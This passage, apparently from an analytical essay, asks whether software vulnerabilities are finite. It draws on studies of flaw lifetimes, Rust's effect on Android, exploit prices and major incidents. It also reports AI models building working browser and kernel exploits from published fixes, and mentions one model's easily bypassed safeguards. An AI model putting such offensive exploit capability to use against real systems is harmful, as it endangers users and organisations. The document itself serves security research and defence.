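Alexopoulos and colleagues asked the same question about Debian and got a different answer. They followed a single release, Debian 7, from May 2013 to November 2017. If vulnerabilities were running out, reports should have fallen as the release aged, but they rose. Some of the software did change during that time, because Debian gives users of old releases newer versions of some programs, such as Firefox. For about a year, the count may also include some flaws that affected only the next release. Even with these caveats, there is no sign in the data that vulnerabilities were running out.

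Vulnerability reports for the programming language PHP suggest why. Researchers reported about four vulnerabilities a quarter in version 5 before version 7 entered Debian, and about ten a quarter afterwards. The new version presumably attracted bug hunters, who found old bugs. Version 5 also had 78 of the 93 vulnerabilities that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017. Similarly, 31 of 38 vulnerabilities reported over a few months of 2017 in version 8 of OpenJDK, a free edition of Java, also affected version 6, which had entered Debian in 2008.

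Few studies measure search effort, which weakens the case for inexhaustible vulnerabilities as much as the case for depletion. If the number of flaws halves while search effort doubles, discoveries stay level, as they would if flaws never ran out and search effort stayed constant. The discovery rate alone therefore can't show which view is right.

The surge in AI-assisted discovery is a larger example of the same problem. Google released more fixes for Chrome in the first ten months of 2026 than it would have in 13 years at its 2025 pace. Some of those fixes may concern new code, but Chrome's modest totals in earlier years were still a poor measure of how many flaws it contained. If an equally intense search now starts to find fewer flaws, that would be much better evidence that the flaws are running out than any earlier study could provide.

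### How long flaws survive

Estimates of how long a vulnerability survives have the same weakness, because they cover only the flaws that people have found.

| Software | Time a flaw survived |
|---|---|
| Linux, 2003–2011 (all the faults studied, not only vulnerabilities) | Median of about 2 years |
| Android | Mean of between 2.4 and 3.7 years |
| Three cryptographic libraries | Median of 4.2 years |
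| Open-source packages on GitHub | Typically 4.2 years before disclosure |

The Android range comes from *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), which traced 549 fixed vulnerabilities and gave a minimum and a maximum lifetime for each, since the date a flaw entered the code is often uncertain. The cryptography figure comes from *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), which studied OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla NSS, libraries that protect much of the internet's traffic. GitHub's estimate is probably too high, because GitHub counted from the earliest version that a security notice listed as affected, and notices often list every version before the fix even if the mistake is more recent.

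Alexopoulos and a different group of colleagues later estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects stay in the code for about four years on average, from roughly two years in Chromium, the code behind Chrome, to seven in OpenSSL. They also found that the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed was increasing. This could be a good sign, because a project that has nearly stopped adding flaws will fix mostly old ones.

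*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) finds that the time developers take to fix a reported flaw has also been getting longer. This trend is easier to interpret, because a longer wait for a fix leaves users exposed for longer.

### A proof of infinite vulnerabilities

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, claim to resolve the question with a proof. They wrote a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, which contains eleven deliberate flaws. Each run writes and compiles a new module with five more. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, and k can be arbitrarily large, so the number of vulnerabilities has no upper limit. They argue that each flaw would qualify for its own CVE identifier, because each sits in a separate component and developers could fix each one independently.

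The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't bear on the dispute between Rescorla on one side and Ozment and Schechter on the other, which was about programs that people use. The Vulnerability Factory has unlimited flaws because it can write unlimited code. Before it runs, it has eleven flaws and a routine for writing more, and deleting that routine would prevent the rest. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate this objection and reply that flaws can exist in what a program does when it runs, as well as in its text. That is true of ordinary software, but the Vulnerability Factory produces new software when it runs.

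A single fixed program, by contrast, can contain only finitely many independently fixable flaws, because its text is finite and has only finitely many places where a programmer could make a separate correction. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos accept that their result doesn't imply that any individual program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that people may be able to find and fix every flaw in a well-engineered one. Their proof establishes the undisputed point that people can always write more software with flaws.

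An earlier argument by Jonathan Spring and Phyllis Illari, which Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also discuss, draws on a theorem that no single procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given type of flaw. The theorem rules out a perfect general-purpose bug finder, but engineers can still prove that a particular program lacks a particular type of flaw, and they sometimes do this for small, critical programs.

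In practice, what matters is how many flaws a program has relative to how quickly people find them, and this varies. The number of original flaws left in OpenBSD seems to have been falling slowly. If the number in Debian was falling, it was too large for the decline to show within four and a half years.

### Hoare's question

Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who had spent much of his career developing ways to prove mathematically that programs are correct, published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* in 1996. Companies were by then running systems of tens of millions of lines, and few people had died from software errors, a claim Hoare based partly on MacKenzie's count of deaths. Researchers had once expected errors to severely limit the size of programs, since professionally written code reached customers with perhaps one to ten errors per thousand lines.

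He credited ordinary engineering habits. Teams reviewed designs and code, tested the parts most likely to fail and fixed errors in widely used products. They also wrote defensive code, which checks for things that should never happen and limits the damage when they do. These habits don't remove every bug, but they tend to remove the ones people run into.

The Linux study supports Hoare on this point. Faults likely to have a visible effect had the shortest lifespans, whether or not they were hard to find, which suggests that developers concentrated on the faults that caused noticeable failures. A program can therefore become more reliable for its users even if the number of remaining bugs grows.

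His argument is much weaker for security. Ordinary users mostly use the same parts of a program, and the bugs there get fixed. Attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried, so a bug that no user would hit in a century may still be useful to them. Software can therefore become more reliable for its users without becoming harder to break into.

### Code written by AI

AI systems write a growing share of code, which could change both its volume and its defect density. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the models learned from insecure code and partly because many of the people using them don't understand security. He gives an example but no data.

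Larger studies from 2025 partly support him. The security company Veracode gave more than 100 AI models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution, and the models chose the insecure one 45% of the time. Newer and larger models did no better on security, although they were better at writing code that worked. Veracode picked tasks where mistakes were likely, so 45% is not the share of ordinary AI-written code that is vulnerable. The company also sells tools for finding such flaws, and it did not test human programmers for comparison.

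Domenico Cotroneo, Cristina Improta and Pietro Liguori compared human and AI code in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), using more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, and the human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. But the AI code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. This study also used static analysis, so the result covers only the mistakes that such tools recognise.

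*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, found no sign that AI assistance made code harder to maintain. In the experiment, 151 people, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a program, some with AI assistance and some without. Other participants then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and their work was of about the same quality, whether or not the code they started from had been written with AI assistance. The experiment didn't test security.

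These studies used AI tools available by about mid-2025, which more capable models have since replaced, so the defect density figures may already be out of date. AI's effect on the amount of code may matter more. If AI lets people write twice as much code at the same defect density, there will be twice as many defects. Schneier points out that some of this code will be less exposed than commercial software, because attackers can't easily obtain a program that one person uses for an afternoon and then deletes. He also expects AI to get better at repairing code, but he is less confident that it will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair has to work without breaking anything else.

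## Where has software security measurably improved?

The best evidence that software can become safer comes from phones and web browsers. A few companies write most of this software, update it automatically and pay outsiders to look for flaws, so they can change how they work and measure the result. Google has done this with Android, where memory-safety flaws used to account for most vulnerabilities.

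### Memory-safety flaws in Android

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. For example, a program written in C might reserve eight bytes for a user's name and use the next byte to record whether the user is an administrator. If the program copies in the name without checking its length, a nine-character name overwrites the administrator byte, and a stranger may gain control of the system. Another common memory-safety flaw is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it back. If an attacker fills that memory in the meantime, the program treats the attacker's data as its own.

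C and C++ leave programmers to prevent these mistakes themselves. Rust, a newer language suited to the same low-level work, checks lengths as the program runs, and its compiler rejects code that might use memory after giving it back. Programmers can lift some of these restrictions inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

Android's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), and then to below 20% in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 such flaws in 2019, and Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024.

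The fall in memory-safety flaws' share of Android vulnerabilities is more convincing than the fall in their number. If researchers had looked less hard at Android, they would have found fewer flaws of every kind, and the share would have stayed about the same. The shares and counts together imply that Android had about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Flaws unrelated to memory safety seem to have risen from about 70 to 114, or by about 60%. A codebase that doubles every six years, as Google assumes in its simulations, would grow by nearly 80% in those five years. Android's programmers therefore probably made other kinds of mistakes about as often per line of code as before.

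The difference between languages is even larger. Google (2022) reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in many of Android's C and C++ components, and no memory-safety flaws in its Rust code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, a buffer overflow in an image decoder that Google caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++.

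An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even at that upper limit, and if people have found only a third of the flaws, Rust's rate would be about 300 times lower than that of C and C++.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or around 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks, which some critics have suggested could be as dangerous as C. That much code would contain about 200 flaws at the historical C and C++ rate, but Google has found one.

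Earlier security measures usually made software slower or more expensive to write, which gave companies a reason to skip them. Vander Stoep reports that Google's programmers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen Rust for easier projects, since this was not a randomised experiment, but many of the same engineers wrote code in both languages.

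### How changing only new code lowers the total

It may seem odd that Android improved so much while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay, because people find and fix them or replace the code that contains them. If the average vulnerability survives for L years, the number left from an initial stock F(0) after t years is:

F(t) = F(0) × e^(−t/L)

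In Android and Chromium, the average vulnerability lifetime L is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code should have e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average lifetime of about four years in open-source projects, which would mean 3.4 times fewer. In both cases most of the risk is in recent code, so a company can soon remove most of it by making only its new code safer.

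For example, a system with 1,000 memory-safety flaws that last 2.5 years on average loses about 400 of them a year. If programmers also add 400 a year, the total stays at 1,000. The table shows what happens if they suddenly add fewer.

| Years after the change | New flaws halved | New flaws cut by 90% | No new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 835 | 703 | 670 |
| 3 | 651 | 371 | 301 |
| 5 | 568 | 222 | 135 |
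| 10 | 509 | 116 | 18 |

This improvement doesn't require rewriting old code. Google's simulation spreads the change over ten years because real teams can't switch overnight, and the amount of unsafe code keeps growing. The number of flaws still falls because the average line of unsafe code is getting older.

Like other estimates of how long flaws survive, the model covers only flaws that people have found, so old code may look safe partly because researchers concentrate on recent changes. This mattered less when attackers and defenders searched in similar ways, but AI tools can now search old code with little effort.

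### Mitigations

A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The best known is address space layout randomisation, which places a program's parts at unpredictable locations in memory each time it starts. An attacker who has found a buffer overflow usually wants to redirect the program to useful code. Randomisation hides where that code is, so the attacker often needs another flaw that reveals an address.

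Sandboxing limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over one of these processes must exploit another flaw to escape it before they can read the user's files. Security researchers call such a series of exploits a chain.

Apple introduced a stronger defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The phone attaches a small secret tag to each piece of memory, and a program needs the matching tag to use that piece. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, and a piece gets a new tag when the program releases it. Overflows and use-after-free errors therefore usually cause a mismatch, and the phone stops the program before the attacker gets any further. Apple reported that its researchers could not adapt the older exploit chains they tried, which is encouraging,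 though Apple was testing its own product.

Mozilla has had something closer to an independent test of a security improvement. After researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared JavaScript objects, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that when it later used AI models to attack the browser, the logs recorded many attempts to escape the same way, and the change had blocked them. Android's one Rust overflow was also unusable on phones with Google's hardened memory allocator, because it leaves protected gaps around large pieces of memory.

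Microsoft has one of the longest records of how often attackers exploit its flaws. Matt Miller, one of its security engineers, reported in a 2019 talk that it had become uncommon for anyone to release an exploit for a Microsoft flaw within 30 days of the fix. When attackers did exploit a flaw, they mostly did so before a fix existed. Yet about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year were still memory-safety flaws, a share that had held for more than a decade. So mitigations probably made Microsoft's flaws less useful to attackers without making them rarer. Miller's data include only detected attacks, and attackers have been using patched flaws more often in 2026.

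### What an exploit costs

If software is becoming harder to attack, exploits should be getting more expensive. Exploit brokers are companies that buy exploits from the people who write them and resell them, mainly to governments. A few publish the prices they offer.

Zerodium, an American broker, offered $1 million in 2015 for a chain of exploits that could take over an iPhone through its browser. In January 2019 it offered up to $2 million for one that needed no action from the victim. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered at most $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019 and between $5 million and $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. Crowdfense's top price therefore rose by 11% to 18% a year, compared with general inflation of about 4%.

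Companies also pay for reports of flaws in their own products, and these "bug bounties" have grown too. Apple's maximum was $200,000 when it started its programme in 2016. In October 2025 it raised its top award from $1 million to $2 million and said bonuses could raise a single payment above $5 million.

But exploit prices depend on demand as well as on how hard exploits are to develop. More governments now buy spyware, which would raise prices even if phones had not become any safer. Prices can also fall when supply grows. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for iPhone chains that needed a click from $1.5 million to $1 million, back to the 2015 figure, because too many people were selling them. Published prices are also maximums, and brokers rarely disclose what they paid.

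An exploit's price also depends on how long it stays usable. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied more than 200 exploits and found that they remained usable for almost seven years on average. If companies started finding the underlying flaws within months, each exploit would be worth less to a buyer, and its price might fall even though security had improved. Rising prices are therefore only moderate evidence of better security.

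The amount of computing a given AI model needs to build a working attack is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on demand. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The researchers gave the model access to fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who merely opened a web page.

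The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the open AI model GLM 5.3 developed an attack in 12 to 48 hours that worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Chrome was probably at least 100 times as expensive to attack this way, though a better model might succeed.

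The $1,000 is not comparable with a broker's millions, because an attack built from a published fix stops working once users install the update. The six successes also weren't independent, because all of them used the same unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159. Even so, a criminal could do a lot of damage in the days before an update arrives.

Other results suggest that exploits became much easier to write during 2026. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) explained in detail how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a single Firefox flaw. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, available only to selected security specialists, had written working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI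 lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. The Linux exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so most attackers would still need another way in.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in impressive results, but the ability of AI models to exploit software is also spreading outside their control. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 came close to a model Anthropic had withheld from the public six months earlier, and that GLM 5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. If attackers can now do cheaply what used to take a skilled team months, some of the security gains that exploit prices suggested may already have disappeared.

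### The hardening of Firefox

Defenders can use the same tools, and Firefox is the best-documented example. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic says this first effort scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla then built its own system, which assigns a model to one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. A report with a working test is much easier to trust than the plausible but false reports that AI tools used to produce.

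Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger the bug, but an attacker would usually need to combine it with others.

Mozilla's monthly figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), add up to 258 security fixes in 2025. Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026 alone. Apart from the 271, the April total includes 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found by other means or fixed in other releases. More than 100 people contributed code.

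Some of these bugs had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. One was in code that Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively (fed huge numbers of malformed inputs to see if it crashes). The weakness in the decay model is that a better search found serious flaws in code that, under that model, should have been among the safest.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that AI bug-finding is good news in the long run. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find every flaw that people can, defenders can find them first. Mozilla says that its engineers designed Firefox so that people could understand it, and that they have seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that "the defects are finite", but warns that AI-written code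 could become too complicated for people to follow, which would undermine the argument.

If Mozilla is right, the supply of new findings should eventually shrink, but it is hard to tell from the number of published CVEs whether it has. Mozilla (2026) lists 54 individual entries for Firefox 154, released in August, mostly from outside researchers, and four more that each cover an unstated number of bugs found internally. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 entries, but by then Mozilla had started to publish a separate entry for each memory-safety bug it found internally (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) therefore warns against comparing the 167 with the entries for earlier releases.

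A fairer comparison is with the 423 individual bugs fixed in April. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after Firefox 158, so its 167 fixes amount to about 12 a day, against 14 a day in April. One release is a small sample, and the figure leaves out minor updates between the main releases. The rate has fallen slightly at most, and it is still far above the 2025 average of less than one a day.

Newer models are still finding serious bugs. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox after Mozilla's engineers had already searched the code with several generations of models. Clubic reports that Mozilla rated all 81 as critical, but "high" seems more likely because Mozilla normally reserves "critical" for flaws that are already public or being exploited. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's engineers were spending 27% of their effort on security fixes in late November,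 up from about 10% a year earlier.

A better test of Mozilla's claim is whether each new model finds fewer serious flaws than the previous model did when it was new. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity bugs, less than half of the 180 that Mythos Preview found, which fits the claim. But different companies ran the two searches and may have spent very different amounts on them.

Firefox also shows how hard it is to copy Android's success. Mozilla adopted Rust early but says it can't halt other work to rewrite decades of C++. Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free errors, including 77 of the 108 rated high-severity. Mozilla's new practice of listing memory-safety bugs individually probably inflates that share, but it is still far higher than Android's.

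Finding bugs faster also creates a problem, because every published fix gives attackers a clue. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* says that Mozilla has moved its minor updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of defence at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next one in the chain.

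### Where the attackers went

Better browsers have probably protected ordinary people from some kinds of attack. In the early 2010s, criminals could rent an "exploit kit", a web page that checked each visitor's browser and plugins for known flaws and installed malware through any that it found. Exploit kits declined sharply after 2016, partly because browsers were phasing out the Flash plugin, which had many of the flaws the kits used.

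Criminals may have moved to other targets rather than stopped. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covered about 12,000 breaches, found that 22% began with stolen or misused credentials and 20% with an exploited vulnerability. Among attacks on vulnerabilities, the share that targeted VPN devices and other equipment at the edge of a company's network rose from 3% to 22% in a year. The share of all breaches that involved a supplier or other third party doubled from 15% to 30%. Skilled attackers seem to have made a similar move, since nearly half of the zero-days Google counted in 2025 were in products for businesses.

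Network devices and WordPress plugins have received much less of the investment that improved browsers. Many network devices don't update themselves, and their owners can't easily install security software on them. WordPress plugins often come from very small developers with no security staff. Attackers with a stolen password can also get into a program that has no flaws.

It is hard to know how much of this is displacement. Companies also bought more VPN devices and cloud services during the same years, particularly when people began working from home, so attacks on these products would have grown even if browsers had not changed. Displacement is also rarely complete. When British banks introduced chip cards in the 2000s, criminals turned from copying cards to using stolen card numbers online, but payment fraud fell slightly as a share of spending between the two cost studies by Anderson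 and colleagues.

An attacker who gives up on browsers presumably moves to a method that was previously less attractive, so hardening browsers should usually reduce harm somewhat, unless the new method turns out to be more profitable. Ransomware may be an example, because a criminal who breaks into a company through its VPN can demand millions, far more than anyone could make from infecting one household's computer. People browsing on an up-to-date phone are probably safer than they were a decade ago, but company losses don't show a similar improvement, and the insurance figures are too mixed to show how much worse those losses would have been without the hardening.

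AI may widen this gap. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects a more dangerous period before defenders eventually gain the advantage, because owners can't or don't update many systems. OpenAI recently had Dragos, an industrial security company, test its least restricted models on a simulated power plant. Starting with very little information, the AI found two zero-days in the plant's engineering software, which held the settings for its protective relays.

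## Are the largest software incidents getting larger?

Hardening phones and browsers protects people from everyday attacks but does less about the rare extreme events that worried Geer in 2015. Since 2017, several incidents that started with one program or one company have each cost a billion dollars or more. A single failure can spread widely because many organisations run the same software or depend on the same supplier.

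### Monoculture and shared suppliers

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) started a long argument about identical software when they warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's near-monopoly had made the world's computers dangerously alike. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. An attack that worked on one Windows machine would work on most others, and each infected machine could attack the next. Spare computers would not help because they would have the same flaw, as Ariane 5's backup unit did. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to push for more than one kind of operating system.

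Microsoft's side replied that variety is expensive and might not help much. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines buy few types of aircraft to save money, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. (Regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.) In a 2004 debate described in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued that attackers would learn to attack two systems instead of one. He added that an attack can do serious damage without reaching most computers, since the Slammer worm had caused great disruption after infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet.

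Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm had infected 1 to 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and updates. He also thought that using two operating systems would add little variety and would expose a network to the flaws of both.

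Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop of experts who considered a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The experts concluded that identical machines are better protected against attacks that exploit careless settings, because specialists can prepare one configuration well, but more exposed to attacks that exploit flaws in the shared code. They therefore recommended going ahead while adding artificial variety, such as address randomisation.

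Schneier's point about differences between computers applies well to worms but less well to software updates, because a worm has to get past each network's defences, whereas customers let their suppliers' updates through. A bad update can reach every customer within minutes. A supplier can also harm many customers that share no software, for example when it handles payments for thousands of companies. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* found that among incidents with several victims, compromises of suppliers caused the largest losses.

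### Four incidents

Many companies in Ukraine filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence used the program's update system to send them NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data that victims could not recover by paying. It then spread automatically through each network by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and by taking passwords from the memory of infected computers and using them to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore bring down many patched ones. NotPetya reached at least 65 countries through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine.

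The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, came from the White House without a published method. Six of the worst-hit companies, including the drugmaker Merck and the shipping line Maersk, reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of other victims' losses. Two RAND researchers put the cost between $3 billion and $57 billion.

Progress Software makes MOVEit, a program for sending large files. In May 2023 a criminal gang called Clop used a zero-day in MOVEit to steal files from about 2,700 organisations, including personal data on more than 90 million people. The gang threatened to publish the files unless it was paid, but did not encrypt anything. Many victims had never used MOVEit themselves, but their payroll or pension contractors had used it with their data.

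Published estimates of MOVEit's cost run from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. They come from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, IBM's average cost per record. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) shows why these estimates are implausible. The method implies that the reinsurer Wilton Re lost $198 million, nearly 80% of its yearly premiums, which would have been hard to miss. Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, prefers a figure of $1 billion, based on private conversations with insurers, who put insured losses at around $700 million. His criticism is convincing, but outsiders can't check his figure.

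Change Healthcare, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, processes claims and payments for much of the American health system. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password, rather than a software flaw, to log in to a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not send claims, and some clinics ran short of money within weeks. The criminals also stole data on about 190 million people. The harm spread because so many organisations relied on one processor.

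Johansmeyer puts the loss from the Change Healthcare attack at $1.6 billion, the top of a range that UnitedHealth projected in April 2024. UnitedHealth later reported a cost of about $3.1 billion for the year. That is the most reliable figure for any of the four incidents, but it is a minimum because it excludes the losses of clinics and pharmacies.

The last case was a faulty update, not an attack. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs in the core of Windows, and on 19 July 2024 it sent all its customers at once a file describing new threats to look for. The file told the program to check a 21st piece of information when the program had supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Most crashed again every time they restarted, so staff had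 to repair them by hand. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

The analytics firm Cyence estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost $1 billion to $3 billion worldwide, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Another firm, Parametrix, estimated $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone. Johansmeyer chose Cyence's figure because insurers' estimates of their own losses were modest. But Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million, nearly 30% of Cyence's best estimate, so the true cost may be higher.

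### The largest incidents of 2025 and 2026

The costliest well-documented incident of 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, for about five weeks from the start of September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of such events, put the loss at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It estimated that the shutdown affected about 5,000 organisations, mostly suppliers and dealers. The loss estimate comes from a model of lost production and depends on how quickly the factories recovered.

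Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to value because the transfers are public. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft until then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026) reports a record theft from another exchange, Binance, during the October 2026 wave of attacks, so that loss was presumably larger.

| Incident | How the harm spread | Reach | Loss estimates |
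|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious update, then automatic spread | At least 65 countries | $10 billion (range $3–57 billion) |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Flaw in a shared program | About 2,700 organisations | $1 billion (others up to $15.8 billion) |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Break-in at a shared supplier | Data on about 190 million people | At least $3.1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 8.5 million computers | $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion |
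| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Shutdown of a large customer | About 5,000 organisations | About $2.5 billion |

Most of the other large incidents of 2026 don't yet have a reliable loss estimate. In October hackers changed refrigeration temperatures at about 700 supermarket sites in France, in some cases to as high as 50°C, and in November similar attacks hit at least nine other European countries. The cost of the ruined food will take time to calculate.

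Counts of affected people can be even less reliable. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, reports that American breaches exposed 343 million records in the first half of 2026, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. That total includes 275 million from one attack on Canvas, an education platform, a figure that came from the attackers. Public filings had confirmed about 18,400 affected people. Without the attackers' claim, the half-year total would be about 68 million.

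### Johansmeyer's list of catastrophes

Johansmeyer has compiled the only long list of such events with a cost for each. He includes only events that cost at least $800 million in today's money and affected a significant number of victims. He chose $800 million instead of $1 billion because it added two more events. The second condition excludes attacks on a single company, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion.

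The second condition is hard to apply consistently. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) treats Jaguar Land Rover as a single-company loss but includes Change Healthcare in its list. In both cases attackers broke into one company, and thousands of others lost money because they depended on it. If supplier concentration is growing, leaving out such cases also hides some of that growth.

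Johansmeyer's 2026 article lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024, which cost $356 billion in total in 2025 dollars. (A summary table in the article adds up to $378 billion, but his averages and percentages match the lower total.) Fourteen of the events, with 82% of the cost, happened between 1998 and 2004. The two most costly were the email worms SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, at about $73 billion each. No event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion.

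Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives $810 billion as the combined cost of MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike and an attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. That figure can't be right, because the same article gives a total of $326.4 billion for all events since 1998. It also gives $8–$10 billion and $5.7 billion for the four events, so "$810 billion" is probably "$8–10 billion" with the dash missing. In Johansmeyer's 2026 article, the costs of the four events add up to $5.3 billion.

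That page also describes catastrophes as smaller but seemingly more frequent, while the 2026 article finds that both frequency and severity have fallen since 1998. Whether frequency has risen or fallen depends on the starting year. The list has only three events between 2009 and 2022, then four in 2023 and 2024. That recent rate of two a year is higher than in the preceding years but the same as from 1998 to 2004, when there were fourteen events in seven years.

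### How far to trust the early figures

Johansmeyer found most of his estimates in news stories, company blogs and lists of the worst computer viruses, which often repeat each other without giving a source. For Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, his only estimate was a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he picked $1 billion. He calls the process subjective and the early figures debatable.

Much of the early total depends on mi2g, a London security firm that did not publish its methods. Johansmeyer based his figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen at least partly on mi2g's estimates, and those four events make up 57% of the list's total cost. Critics at the time accused mi2g of exaggerating the threat, which Johansmeyer oddly treats as a sign of the firm's credibility. The 2003 monoculture report also used mi2g's figures, so its agreement with his list does not independently confirm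 his figures.

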